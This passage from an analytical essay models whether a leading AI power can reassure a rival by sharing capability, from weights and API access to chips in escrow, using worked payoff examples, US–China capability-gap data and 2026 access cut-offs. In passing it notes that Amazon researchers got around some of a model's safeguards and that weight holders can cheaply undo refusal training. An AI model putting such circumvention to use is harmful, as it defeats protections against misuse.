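The leader in the example started with a 0.6 chance of dominance if it kept everything and the rival stood aside. A larger lead would raise that chance and make both refusal and the transfer more attractive to a dominance-seeker. If it refuses, more of the lead survives the rival's opposition, and if it makes the transfer, a package of a given size leaves more of the lead intact.

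Let L be the leader's starting chance of dominance, with the other figures unchanged. Opposition halves that chance and brings a separate loss of 10, the transfer brings a loss of 4, and a dominance-seeker values dominance at 100. Suppose the leader can offer one package, which lowers its chance by 0.4, or to zero if L is below 0.4. Its chance is then q = L/2 if it refuses and p = max(L − 0.4, 0) if it makes the transfer. A dominance-seeker refuses when q exceeds p by more than (c − k)/V = (10 − 4)/100 = 0.06.

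The package separates the two kinds of leader only when the starting chance, L, is between about 0.12 and 0.68. A dominance-seeker refuses the package when q − p is more than 0.06. If L is below 0.4, p is zero and q − p is L/2, which is more than 0.06 when L is above 0.12. If L is above 0.4, q − p is 0.4 − L/2, which shrinks as L grows and reaches 0.06 at L = 0.68.

| Starting chance (L) | Dominance-seeker makes the transfer, rival stands aside | Dominance-seeker refuses, rival opposes | Better choice for a dominance-seeker |
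|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 5 − 10 = −5 | Transfer |
| 0.5 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 25 − 10 = 15 | Refuse |
| 0.8 | 40 − 4 = 36 | 40 − 10 = 30 | Transfer |

A security-seeker gets −4 from the transfer and −10 from refusing in every row, so it always prefers the transfer.

When the leader's chance of dominance is 0.1, a dominance-seeker is too unlikely to win for a fight to be worthwhile. The rival also hardly needs reassurance. With prior trust of 0.5, it would expect to lose 5 by standing aside and 5.5 by opposing, so it would leave the leader alone even without a transfer. At 0.5, the package removes most of what a dominance-seeker hopes to gain, so it would rather face opposition. At 0.8, a dominance-seeker that shares gives up half its chance of dominance but keeps 0.4, the same chance it would have if opposed, so looking peaceful saves it 6 without leaving it worse off.

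A leader that is further ahead must therefore give up more to show that it does not seek dominance. To expose a dominance-seeker, the package must remove at least half the starting chance, L, plus 0.06, or 0.46 when L is 0.8. A security-seeker may be unwilling to give up that much. If each 0.1 of its chance that it gives up lowers its payoff by 2.5, it will give up at most 0.4 before it would rather face opposition. When L is above 0.8, opposition alone would remove more than 0.4, so no transfer that a security-seeker would make can distinguish it from a dominance-seeker.

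The upper end of the band depends on the assumption that opposition halves the leader's chance of dominance whether its lead is large or small. A leader far enough ahead might withstand sabotage and win any arms race. If opposition cut its chance only from 0.8 to 0.6, a dominance-seeker would get 50 from refusing and 36 from the transfer, so it would refuse. A large lead therefore makes a transfer uninformative only while the rival can still seriously reduce the leader's chance. To interpret a transfer, the rival has to judge both how far ahead the leader is and how well its own opposition would work against a lead of that size.

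### Measuring the gap between the United States and China

Because nobody can observe L, analysts measure how far apart the two countries' models are, usually in months. The research organisation Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

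In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January, the best open models had been four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index. Many of the open models are Chinese, but the comparison is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Points also convert only loosely into months. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months rather than four.

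The lead is hard to measure partly because developers release models in jumps. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can date the gap from the frontier model that scores just above the lagging model or from the one just below it, but one of these overestimates the time and the other underestimates it. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines.

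The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also fitted trend lines. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model solves a task rises with the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. It estimated both from which tasks each model solved, giving equal weight to cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

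DeepSeek's own figures put its model level with American ones released only two months earlier. CAISI attributes much of the difference to the choice of tests. It used some that were not public, and says that it settled on its list before seeing the results. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, but it published its scores test by test, and they show that the gap varies a great deal:

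| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32%, partly estimated |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |

This helps to explain how an eight-month gap can coexist with reports of near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's estimate that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead. A percentage difference in scores is a poor measure of how many months one country is behind, and it shrinks on any test that both countries' models have nearly mastered. A rival worried about subjugation has more reason to look at the cyber result than at the mathematics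 result.

Chinese developers have released newer models since CAISI's test. After one of them, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, DW described China as only a few months behind. CAISI's trend lines cover publicly released models, as most such comparisons do. If the leader keeps a stronger model for its own use, the true gap is larger than the rival can measure from outside.

### Which part of the lead a copied model closes

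If the leader handed over the weights of its best model, the rival would immediately catch up on every test in the table, but it would not gain any chips. Computing power determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments it can carry out to build the next one, so a rival with far fewer chips would still get less from the same model.

Comparisons in months can miss a lead in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computing power to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, yet Grok 4 scored only about two points higher on Epoch's index. Epoch labels both computing estimates speculative, and the scores are uncertain enough that the order could be reversed. OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of the training compute, also a speculative estimate. Even so, two countries can have models of similar ability and very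 different amounts of computing power to run them.

Part of the lead also comes from AI's contribution to AI research. scaling01's list of what makes up a lead includes talent, the speed-up that new AI gives its developers, and how fast each component is growing. A copied model would give the rival the same AI help with research as the leader, but the rival would still have fewer chips to run the experiments the model proposed, and it might not know how the leader had trained the model. The weights would let the rival run and adapt the current model but wouldn't show it how to build the next one. On Epoch's trend, the frontier advances by more than a point a month, so a copy falls behind unless the rival can improve it or receives another.

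In the example with L = 0.6, a transfer costing 4 had to reduce the leader's chance of dominance by at least 0.36 to expose a dominance-seeker. Sharing a copy of the leader's model would do that only if the gap between current models accounted for at least three-fifths of that chance. Suppose it accounted for half, with the rest coming from chips and faster research. Giving away the model would leave the leader with a 0.3 chance, and a dominance-seeker would expect 26 from the transfer and 20 from refusing. It would therefore hand over its best model, so the rival would learn nothing about the leader's aims from the transfer. The leader would have to share know-how or computing power as well to make the transfer informative.

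These shares are invented, and the real ones can't be worked out from any measurement of the gap in months. They would also depend on whether such a lead could ever become decisive. But the more a lead rests on chips and the pace of research, the less giving away model weights shows that the leading power does not seek dominance.

### A lead that keeps growing

A leader's intentions are harder to judge when its advantage is growing than when it is merely large. Yoder argued in 2026 that power shifts weaken reassurance in two ways. First, a rising state behaves well while others can still punish it, so they learn little about how it will behave once they cannot. Second, a hostile state has a reason to hide its aims, because early opposition could stop its rise. The declining state most needs to know the rising state's intentions at the start, while it can still act, but that is when the rising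 state's good behaviour is least informative.

Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. China had shown few signs of wanting to overturn the international order, but American observers knew that even a hostile China would cooperate as long as doing so let its economy grow. The United States remained uncertain and hedged, competing with China without going to war to stop its rise. In a contest over AI, the United States would be the rising power, and China would have to judge whether American restraint reflected its real intentions.

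The effect of future growth on a capability transfer depends on whether opposition would prevent that growth. The chances p and q concern whether the leader will eventually dominate, so they should include any growth still to come. In the original example, a dominance-seeker expects 16 from the transfer and 20 from refusing. If faster AI research adds 0.15 to its chance whatever the rival does, it expects 31 from the transfer and 35 from refusing, so it still refuses. But if opposition would prevent the growth, refusing brings only 20 and the transfer brings 31. A dominance-seeker then has a strong reason to share its current model, because it can avoid opposition and rely on its later models.

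This is Yoder's second mechanism, and it seems especially relevant to AI. A rival might be able to slow research by sabotaging data centres or cutting off supplies, but would find it much harder to undo an advantage the leader already has. In that case, a dominance-seeker benefits most from peace just when its lead is starting to accelerate, so a single transfer is weakest as evidence then. A transfer that also slowed the leader's growth, or sped up the rival's, would be harder for a dominance-seeker to imitate.

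*Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models reassurance under shifting power and finds that a declining state can make a rising state's cooperation more believable by practising limited containment short of war. A hostile rising state gains less from pretending to be friendly if it will meet some resistance anyway. In the model, the signals are informative enough to avert preventive war even under large power shifts, though states with compatible goals still compete to a limited extent.

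The same idea can fix the case of L = 0.8, where a dominance-seeker preferred the transfer by 36 to 30. Suppose the rival hedges by responding to the transfer with a quarter of its full opposition, which lowers the leader's payoff by 2.5 and reduces its remaining chance by an eighth. The transfer is now worth 28.5 to a dominance-seeker (35 − 4 − 2.5), so it refuses. A security-seeker gets −6.5, still better than −10, and makes the transfer. This works only if the rival keeps hedging even after the transfer has convinced it. If the leader expects the hedging to stop, a dominance-seeker again does better by imitating a security-seeker. A hedge will be most credible when the rival would keep it up for other reasons, as it might with its own AI programme.

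A different remedy is to test the rising state's intentions. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) shows that a declining state can do this by withdrawing from a region and watching what the rising state does there. Hostile rising states tend to seize the opportunity, so restraint becomes better evidence of good intentions. The test works best while the declining state is still strong. A rival in AI would need to find some freedom it could safely grant the leader, and it might have none left once its position became desperate.

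Haynes and Yoder (2020), in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, reach a more hopeful result for issues on which states disagree about what counts as cooperation. A state that does not know what the other side would find friendly cannot easily fake friendliness, so it pursues its real goals and reveals them. This could apply to disputes over how to regulate AI, but it applies less to capability transfers, because even a state seeking dominance can usually guess that its rival would like more capability.

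*Putting Yourself Out There*, by Schram and Yoder, probably has the model closest to a transfer. In it, a rising state chooses how far to revise the status quo, which determines how large the power shift will be. The declining state can respond with anything from inaction to full-scale war. They find that having limited responses available prevents war and lets the rising state show its preferences by holding back.

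Yoder acknowledges in a 2026 article that these results limit the article's argument. Under shifting power, signals can still give states with compatible goals enough information to avoid all-out preventive war. But when the shift is large, often no signal fully distinguishes these states from hostile ones, and they end up in costly competition. This suggests that transferring AI capability during rapid growth might lower the risk of war without earning the leader much trust.

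### Sharing as payment

A leader might also share technology to get something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race in which the leader passes on some of its discoveries and the trailing state stops its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while checking that they are not building weapons.

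In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI, one discovery at a time. In each period, a state can spend 1 on research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has some chance of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, benefits the state that makes it and harms the other in every later period. Ordinary discoveries are also valuable to a state, and more valuable if the other state doesn't have them.

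Under the bargain, each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the rival an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. The rival does no research. If either state breaks the agreement, both go back to racing permanently. The rival gets a steady supply of tested technology for free, and both states face fewer accidents because only the leader experiments.

Sometimes the bargain works only if the lead is neither too small nor too large. In Stafford and Trager's worked example, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. When the leader is only one ahead, the rival would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. When the leader is three or more ahead, the leader expects to win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries. This pattern occurs when discoveries come quickly, each has only a small chance of being the breakthrough, ordinary discoveries are moderately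 valuable, and the stakes of the breakthrough are high.

High stakes help the bargain because they make the leader more afraid of losing, so it is willing to give something up for the rival's restraint even from further ahead. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm to whichever state lost the race from 4 to 1 per period, and changed nothing else, the bargain failed at every gap. The rival would have accepted it however close it was, but the leader no longer thought the rival's restraint was worth what it had to give up. When ordinary discoveries are less valuable, the middle range also disappears, but because a rival that is far enough behind stops racing with or without an agreement.

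Both states in the basic model know each other's payoffs, so the rival already knows the leader's aims and sharing reveals nothing about them. The leader shares because the rival's restraint is worth more to it than the discoveries it gives away. It is also certain to reach the breakthrough first, and it keeps the last discovery for itself. These terms would suit a dominance-seeker very well. To show that the leader does not seek dominance, a transfer has to lower its chance of achieving it, but Stafford and Trager's bargain may raise that chance. A leader that offered the bargain might be a security-seeker afraid of accidents or a dominance-seeker that wants its rival out of the way.

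In the model, the rival can only race or abstain. A rival that feared subjugation would also consider sabotage and war, and might refuse any offer to leave the race. The model therefore fits better when the rival expects to lose influence or income than when it fears for its independence.

Sharing technology has an advantage over paying money because it keeps the rival close enough to punish a broken promise. If the leader pays cash instead, its lead keeps growing until the rival can no longer threaten to race, and the leader can then stop paying. A rival that foresees this may reject the deal from the start. In some cases a technology-sharing deal holds even if the rival can do research in secret, or if the rival cannot see what the leader has discovered and receives discoveries on a fixed schedule.

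Stafford and Trager see the same exchange in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They acknowledge a historian's objection that the United States had not committed to helping states that gave up the bomb. Either way, the superpowers shared reactors and kept their arsenals, so other states learned little from the help about what the superpowers meant to do with their weapons.

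### When the rival learns how far behind it is

A transfer also gives the rival a close look at the leader's technology, and so at the size of the gap. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, ask whether such knowledge makes a race safer. Two states each have some capability and choose how much of it to spend on safety. Spending on safety lowers the chance of a disaster if that state wins, but also lowers its performance in the race. If the states' performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

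e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. Luck matters a great deal when m is low, but even a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory when m is high.

Learning the true gap can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover that they are far apart, because neither expects the one behind to catch up, but they cut back on safety to get in front if they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge except in highly decisive races. They cite the Manhattan Project as a case where ignorance encouraged risk, since American scientists did not know how little progress Germany had made towards a bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known.

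A capability transfer both reveals the gap and narrows it, so it can move two states from the safer situation into the more dangerous one. Suppose a state is 0.1 behind in performance and can catch up by giving up 0.1 of safety. At m = 2, this raises its chance of winning from 45% to 50%, which is hardly worth the risk. At m = 10, it raises the chance from 27% to 50%. If the gap were 0.5 at m = 10, the same sacrifice would leave the state's chance below 2%, so the state would have little reason to make it.

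The danger grows if the losing state's AI can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is riskier the more the eventual loser's safety matters relative to the winner's. A leader that shares capability with a rushing rival may therefore raise the risk of an accident that harms both. That risk adds to k, the cost of the transfer, and is likely to be highest in a decisive race between close competitors.

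## Access that can be withdrawn and weights that cannot

A leader could share AI capability in several forms, from a cut of the profits to the chips themselves, and some are much easier to take back than others. In the example, the transfer exposed a dominance-seeker because it permanently lowered the leader's chance of dominance from 0.6 to 0.2. If a dominance-seeker can grant something now and withdraw it once its advantage becomes decisive, it gives up much less, so it has more reason to imitate a security-seeker.

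### What the leader could hand over

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. The boundary is blurry, since a very large payment that the giver cannot revoke starts to resemble power-sharing.

Justen's list of benefits includes money, energy supplies and new medical technology, and excludes anything likely to make the United States lose its lead in AI. That makes the benefits easy to trade, but it also means that a dominance-seeker can give them away without hurting its prospects. It can therefore match anything a security-seeker offers, as it can with any sunk cost. Sharing benefits could distinguish a security-seeker from a dominance-seeker only if the rival turned them into AI capability very efficiently, which is unlikely if it cannot buy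 advanced chips.

Benefits might still keep the peace by giving the rival a reason to stand aside. With no signal and prior trust of 0.5, the rival expected to lose 30 by standing aside and 18 by opposing. A benefit worth more than 12 would change its choice if opposing meant forfeiting that benefit. But the rival would learn nothing about the leader's aims, and a leader that became dominant could withdraw the benefit.

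When a rival uses a model over the internet, the model stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can slow it down, filter its answers and watch what users ask. When the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to detect misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A rival government would hesitate to do military research through an account that the leader could read.

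The leader can also offer its rival a restricted version of its model and keep a less restricted one for itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for example, explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable blocks many requests about cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

A rival that has the weights can run, study and retrain the model on its own chips. Patell and Guest cite research showing that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. The rival would therefore get abilities that the developer had tried to block.

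Training methods and data let the rival build its own models, including successors to the leader's current one. The leader cannot make the rival's engineers forget what they have learned. But the leader could leave out an important step, and the rival might discover this only after an expensive training run.

Chips allow the rival to train models and run many copies of them. If chips are scarce, every chip the rival receives is one the leader does not have. Justen suggests that the leader could offer computing power only for running existing models, or use future hardware controls to block certain kinds of training.

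| What the leader shares | What the rival can do with it | Can the leader take it back? | Likely effect on the leader's chance of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic benefits | Spend or use them | It can stop future payments | Very small |
| Access over the internet | Use the model within the developer's limits | Yes, within hours | Lower, but only while access lasts |
| Weights | Run and change the model on its own chips | No | Lower at first, with the effect fading as newer models arrive |
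| Training methods and data | Train its own models | No | Lower for longer, if the rival has enough chips |
| Rented chips | Train and run models remotely | Yes | Lower, but only while the rental lasts |
| Shipped chips | Train and run models at home | No, but it can refuse to replace them | Lower until the chips are obsolete |

### The chance of taking it back

Let r be the chance that the leader can take the transfer back in time, meaning once the rival can no longer mount effective opposition but before the contest is over. If the leader succeeds, its chance of dominance returns to 0.6. If it fails, its chance stays at 0.2. A dominance-seeker that makes the transfer therefore has a remaining chance of

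0.2(1 − r) + 0.6r = 0.2 + 0.4r.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a leader that seeks it, and making a transfer lowers that leader's payoff by 4. If r is the probability of a timely recall, the leader expects 16 + 40r from making the transfer and 20 from refusing. It therefore does better by imitating a leader that does not seek dominance whenever r exceeds 0.1. With a one-in-five chance of a timely recall, it expects 24 from the transfer and will make it.

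A larger transfer can still show that the leader does not seek dominance when r is higher, but only slightly higher. If the transfer would leave the leader with a chance p of dominance while it lasted, a dominance-seeker would benefit from making it when r is above (0.24 − p)/(0.6 − p), which is 0.28 at p = 0.1. Even if the transfer removed the leader's whole chance of dominance while it lasted, a dominance-seeker would make it once r was above 0.4.

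The timing matters because an early withdrawal would gain the leader nothing. If it cut off access while the rival could still oppose it as effectively as at the start, its chance of success would be 0.3 rather than 0.2. That would add 10 to its payoff, but the rival's opposition would take 10 away. A dominance-seeker would therefore wait until the rival could oppose it less effectively. Justen expects the usual ways of making promises credible to fail at about that point, since a leader with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to break almost any commitment with little harm to itself.

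A rival keeps what it learned from access even after the leader withdraws it. In distillation, for example, developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot, one of the companies it named, has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. Even access that the leader was certain to cut off could expose a dominance-seeker if the rival kept enough from it to hold the leader's chance at 0.24 or below. Distillation alone seems unlikely to give a rival that much. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that safeguards against distillation have helped to delay the next flagship model from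 the Chinese company Z.AI, which suggests that developers who rely on the method need a continuing supply of answers.

Revocable access also leaves the rival exposed to a change of government. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift" problem, in which a restrained state becomes aggressive because different people take charge or because growing power changes the aims of those already in charge. Suppose the rival is certain the present government is a security-seeker but fears that a later one will seek dominance. The rival would lose 100 if dominated and 3 by opposing the leader, and opposition would halve the leader's chance of dominance. If the later government could withdraw the transfer in time, the rival should oppose the leader now if it puts the chance of such a change above 10%. If the transfer were permanent and left the leader with a 20% chance of dominance, that threshold would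 rise to 30%.

### Cut-offs in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on the use of its models in China to Chinese-controlled firms elsewhere. The rule covers any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that governments such as China's can compel these firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It adds that the firms might build products for hostile militaries or use distillation to improve their own models.

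At first, developers withheld the most capable cybersecurity models of 2026 from most users. In April, Anthropic released an early version of Mythos to only 40 American and British institutions, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked for access at a closed meeting in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to a New York Times report summarised in Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

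On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to a source familiar with the company cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

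The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. It trained a new filter, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos four days earlier, while foreign partners were still waiting.

The interruption was short, but users had little time to prepare for it. A former US cyber official said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that many of the companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find security flaws and test their defences. A rival that depended on a model for its defences could lose them when it most needed them. It would also have to decide quickly whether it faced a technical dispute or the start of a bid for dominance.

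*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI later gave a group of cybersecurity customers early access to GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (Gulf News).

These episodes show how quickly a leader could end a transfer meant to reassure a rival, though none of them involved such a transfer. Anthropic wanted to keep its models available in June and could not, so a developer's promise of lasting access is worth little unless its government makes the same promise. A leader might hesitate to cut off a rival if it also had to cut off its own citizens and allies, but it could avoid that problem by giving the rival separate accounts. For access over the internet, r is probably much closer to 1 than to 0.1.

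Rented computing power is slower to withdraw but still revocable. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). A decision in Washington could therefore cut Chinese companies off from chips they rent from foreign firms abroad.

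### A copy that ages

A leading power cannot withdraw weights that others have copied, but the copied model becomes less useful as the leader trains successors. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, a copied model is a generation behind after six months.

As the copied weights age, a dominance-seeker benefits much as it would from a recall. Suppose that handing over the weights lowers the leader's chance from 0.6 to 0.2 on the first day, but that this effect halves every year. If the contest is decided a year later, the leader's chance is back to 0.4. A dominance-seeker then expects 36 from the transfer and 20 from refusing, so it would make the transfer too. The transfer exposes a dominance-seeker only if the copy still lowers the leader's chance by at least 0.36 when the contest is decided, which it would do for only about eight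 weeks. Even a transfer that removed the leader's whole chance at first would expose a dominance-seeker for only about nine months.

Given these figures, sharing models one to three generations old, as Justen suggests, seems a poor way to reassure a rival. A model that is already a year behind when the rival receives it has lost half its effect before the rival can use it. Sharing old models may still be a sensible way to spread the benefits of AI, but a power seeking dominance could do it at little risk.

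The rival also needs chips to run the model. Z.AI designed its delayed model, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte per parameter, a single copy would fill the memory of more than 20 H200 chips. A country that wanted thousands of copies working on research or cyber operations would need many more. Chips also limit how fast a rival can build successors. A person quoted by The Business Times said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall.

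Better design may reduce the need for chips. Z.AI says that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. A rival with skilled engineers could also retrain the copied weights or use the model to speed up its own research, so the effect of the transfer might grow instead of fading. That is more likely if the leader also shares its training methods. The leader would find it hard to predict what the rival could do with the weights.

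### Mistakes that the leader cannot undo

A permanent transfer is more dangerous for a security-seeker as well. The rival may turn out to be aggressive, or a friendly government may give way to a hostile one that inherits the model. If the leader had provided access only over the internet, it could end that access when it saw the danger, but it could not take back weights it had handed over.

Suppose that the transfer's expected loss of 4 consists of 1 from handing over the capability and 3 from the risk of misuse, because there is a 15% chance that the rival will do 20 units of harm with it. If that chance rises above 45%, the expected loss exceeds 10 and a security-seeker would rather face opposition.

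A transfer that the leader might be able to recall can sometimes distinguish a security-seeker from a dominance-seeker when a permanent one cannot. Suppose the chance of misuse is 50%, and r is also the chance of recalling the transfer before the rival does any harm. The expected loss from the transfer is then 11 − 10r. A security-seeker makes the transfer if r is at least 0.1, because this loss is then no more than the 10 it would lose from opposition. A dominance-seeker expects 9 + 50r from the transfer, which is more than 20 only when r is above 0.22. The transfer therefore separates the two kinds of leader when r is between 0.1 and 0.22.

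This range narrows as the leader's distrust grows. When the chance of misuse is 60%, its two limits meet at 25%. Above 60%, any recall power strong enough to satisfy a security-seeker would also tempt a dominance-seeker. A government would also struggle to build a recall mechanism that worked between 10% and 22% of the time, let alone convince its rival that it had.

### Transfers in instalments

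Repeated small transfers might limit what an honest leader risks. Justen recommends reversible steps for states that distrust each other, much as Kydd recommends small first steps. For example, China might pause part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke an agreement. Reversibility protects China here, but reversible steps by the leader would be weak evidence of its intentions.

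Suppose that the leader divides the transfer into four permanent steps. Each step lowers its chance of dominance by 0.1 and directly subtracts 1 from its payoff. If it stops early, the rival immediately opposes it. A dominance-seeker that stopped after one step would have a 0.5 chance of dominance, which the rival's opposition would halve. Its expected payoff would be 14 (25 − 10 − 1), compared with 16 from completing all four steps and 20 from refusing at the start, so it refuses the first step. Taking the first step reveals as much about a leader as making the whole transfer at once, because the leader expects to have to finish.

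That result depends on the rival having time to respond. Suppose that after each of the first three steps, the contest might be decided before the rival can act, with the leader's chance of dominance being whatever it is at that point. If the probability of such an early decision is above about 6% after each step, a dominance-seeker does better by starting the series. It may win while its chance of dominance is still 0.5 or 0.4, before it has to hand over the rest. Instalments are therefore a poor test when AI is advancing in sudden jumps.

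A security-seeking leader can greatly reduce the risk of misuse by sharing capability in instalments. If there is a 50% chance that the rival would misuse the transfer, handing over everything at once carries an expected loss of 11. If misuse became visible after the first of four equal steps, the leader could stop there, and the expected loss would fall to about 3. But an aggressive rival has reason to behave well until it has received the last instalment, which would bring the expected loss back to 11.

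Regular transfers could also deal with ageing weights. If a copy's effect halves every year, the leader in the example would have to send a new model about every eight weeks to keep its chance of dominance from rising above 0.24. If the leader stopped sending models, the rival would still have the last one, whereas with internet access it might lose everything within hours. The rival would notice a missed delivery while its copy was still nearly up to date, so it would have some time to start opposing the leader, provided that the leader had not kept a much stronger model in reserve.

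### Chips in another country

Patell and Guest propose a form of escrow for computing power. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked its rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Under ordinary escrow, the leader could wait until it got its assets back and then attack. Keeping the chips abroad and using them remotely indefinitely addresses this weakness. Patell and Guest also consider returning the assets a fixed time after the leader's AI reaches a certain level. That would give the rival only a limited period of safety, though it could use the time to catch up or negotiate.

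If the chips were only a penalty, they would raise the same problem as the penalty for breaking a promise, which may be too small to deter the leader. Patell and Guest suggest that the amount in escrow might grow with the leader's economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as historical artefacts. Chips have an advantage over money because the leader may need them to achieve dominance.

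Suppose that losing the chips would lower the leader's chance from 0.6 to 0.2, and that the leader gives up 4 under the arrangement, as it does with the transfer in the example. The arrangement would then expose a dominance-seeker only if the host could seize or destroy the chips at least nine times in ten. A leader with powerful AI might recover them by force. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. That would make an attack harder, but it is hard to be confident that the host would succeed 90% of the time against a state with a decisive advantage.

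Seizing the chips might also come too late. The leader could use them to train a model or design a weapon, copy the results home, and then attack. The threat of seizure works only while the leader depends on the chips abroad.

Finding a suitable host would be difficult too. The American rule of November 2026 applies to data centres in any country, and the Commerce Department said it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA. A host that depended on American trade or protection might not dare to seize American chips, while one strong enough to defy Washington might seize them for its own use or steal the models running on them. A security-seeker would have to count that risk against the arrangement. Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today,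 and are not sure it should.

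## What decisive advantage is worth to each kind of power

Patell and Guest's escrow might fail because dominance could be worth more to the leader than anything it deposited. With a capability transfer, a larger prize can make the signal more convincing, because a leader that gives away part of its chance at an enormous prize probably doesn't want it. This holds only if the transfer leaves the leader with a worse chance of dominance than it would have if the rival opposed it.

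In the example, a leader that makes the transfer loses 4 instead of the 10 it would lose from opposition, so it saves 6. It also ends up with a chance p of dominance instead of q. Its net gain from making the transfer rather than refusing is therefore

6 − (q − p)V.

If p is below q, a higher V makes refusal more attractive. If p is above q, the second term changes sign and a higher V makes imitation more attractive. The table shows what a dominance-seeker expects from three transfers when opposition would leave it with a chance of 0.3.

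| Chance of dominance after the transfer (p) | Payoff from the transfer at V = 100 (refusing brings 20) | Payoff from the transfer at V = 1,000 (refusing brings 290) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 196 |
| 0.27 | 23 | 266 |
| 0.35 | 31 | 346 |

At p = 0.2, the dominance-seeker prefers refusal by 4 when the prize is 100 and by 94 when it is 1,000. At p = 0.35, it prefers the transfer by 11 with the smaller prize and by 56 with the larger. The larger prize changes its decision only at p = 0.27, where the transfer saves it 6 but lowers its chance of winning the prize by three percentage points. Those points are worth 3 when the prize is 100, so it makes the transfer, and 30 when the prize is 1,000, so it refuses.

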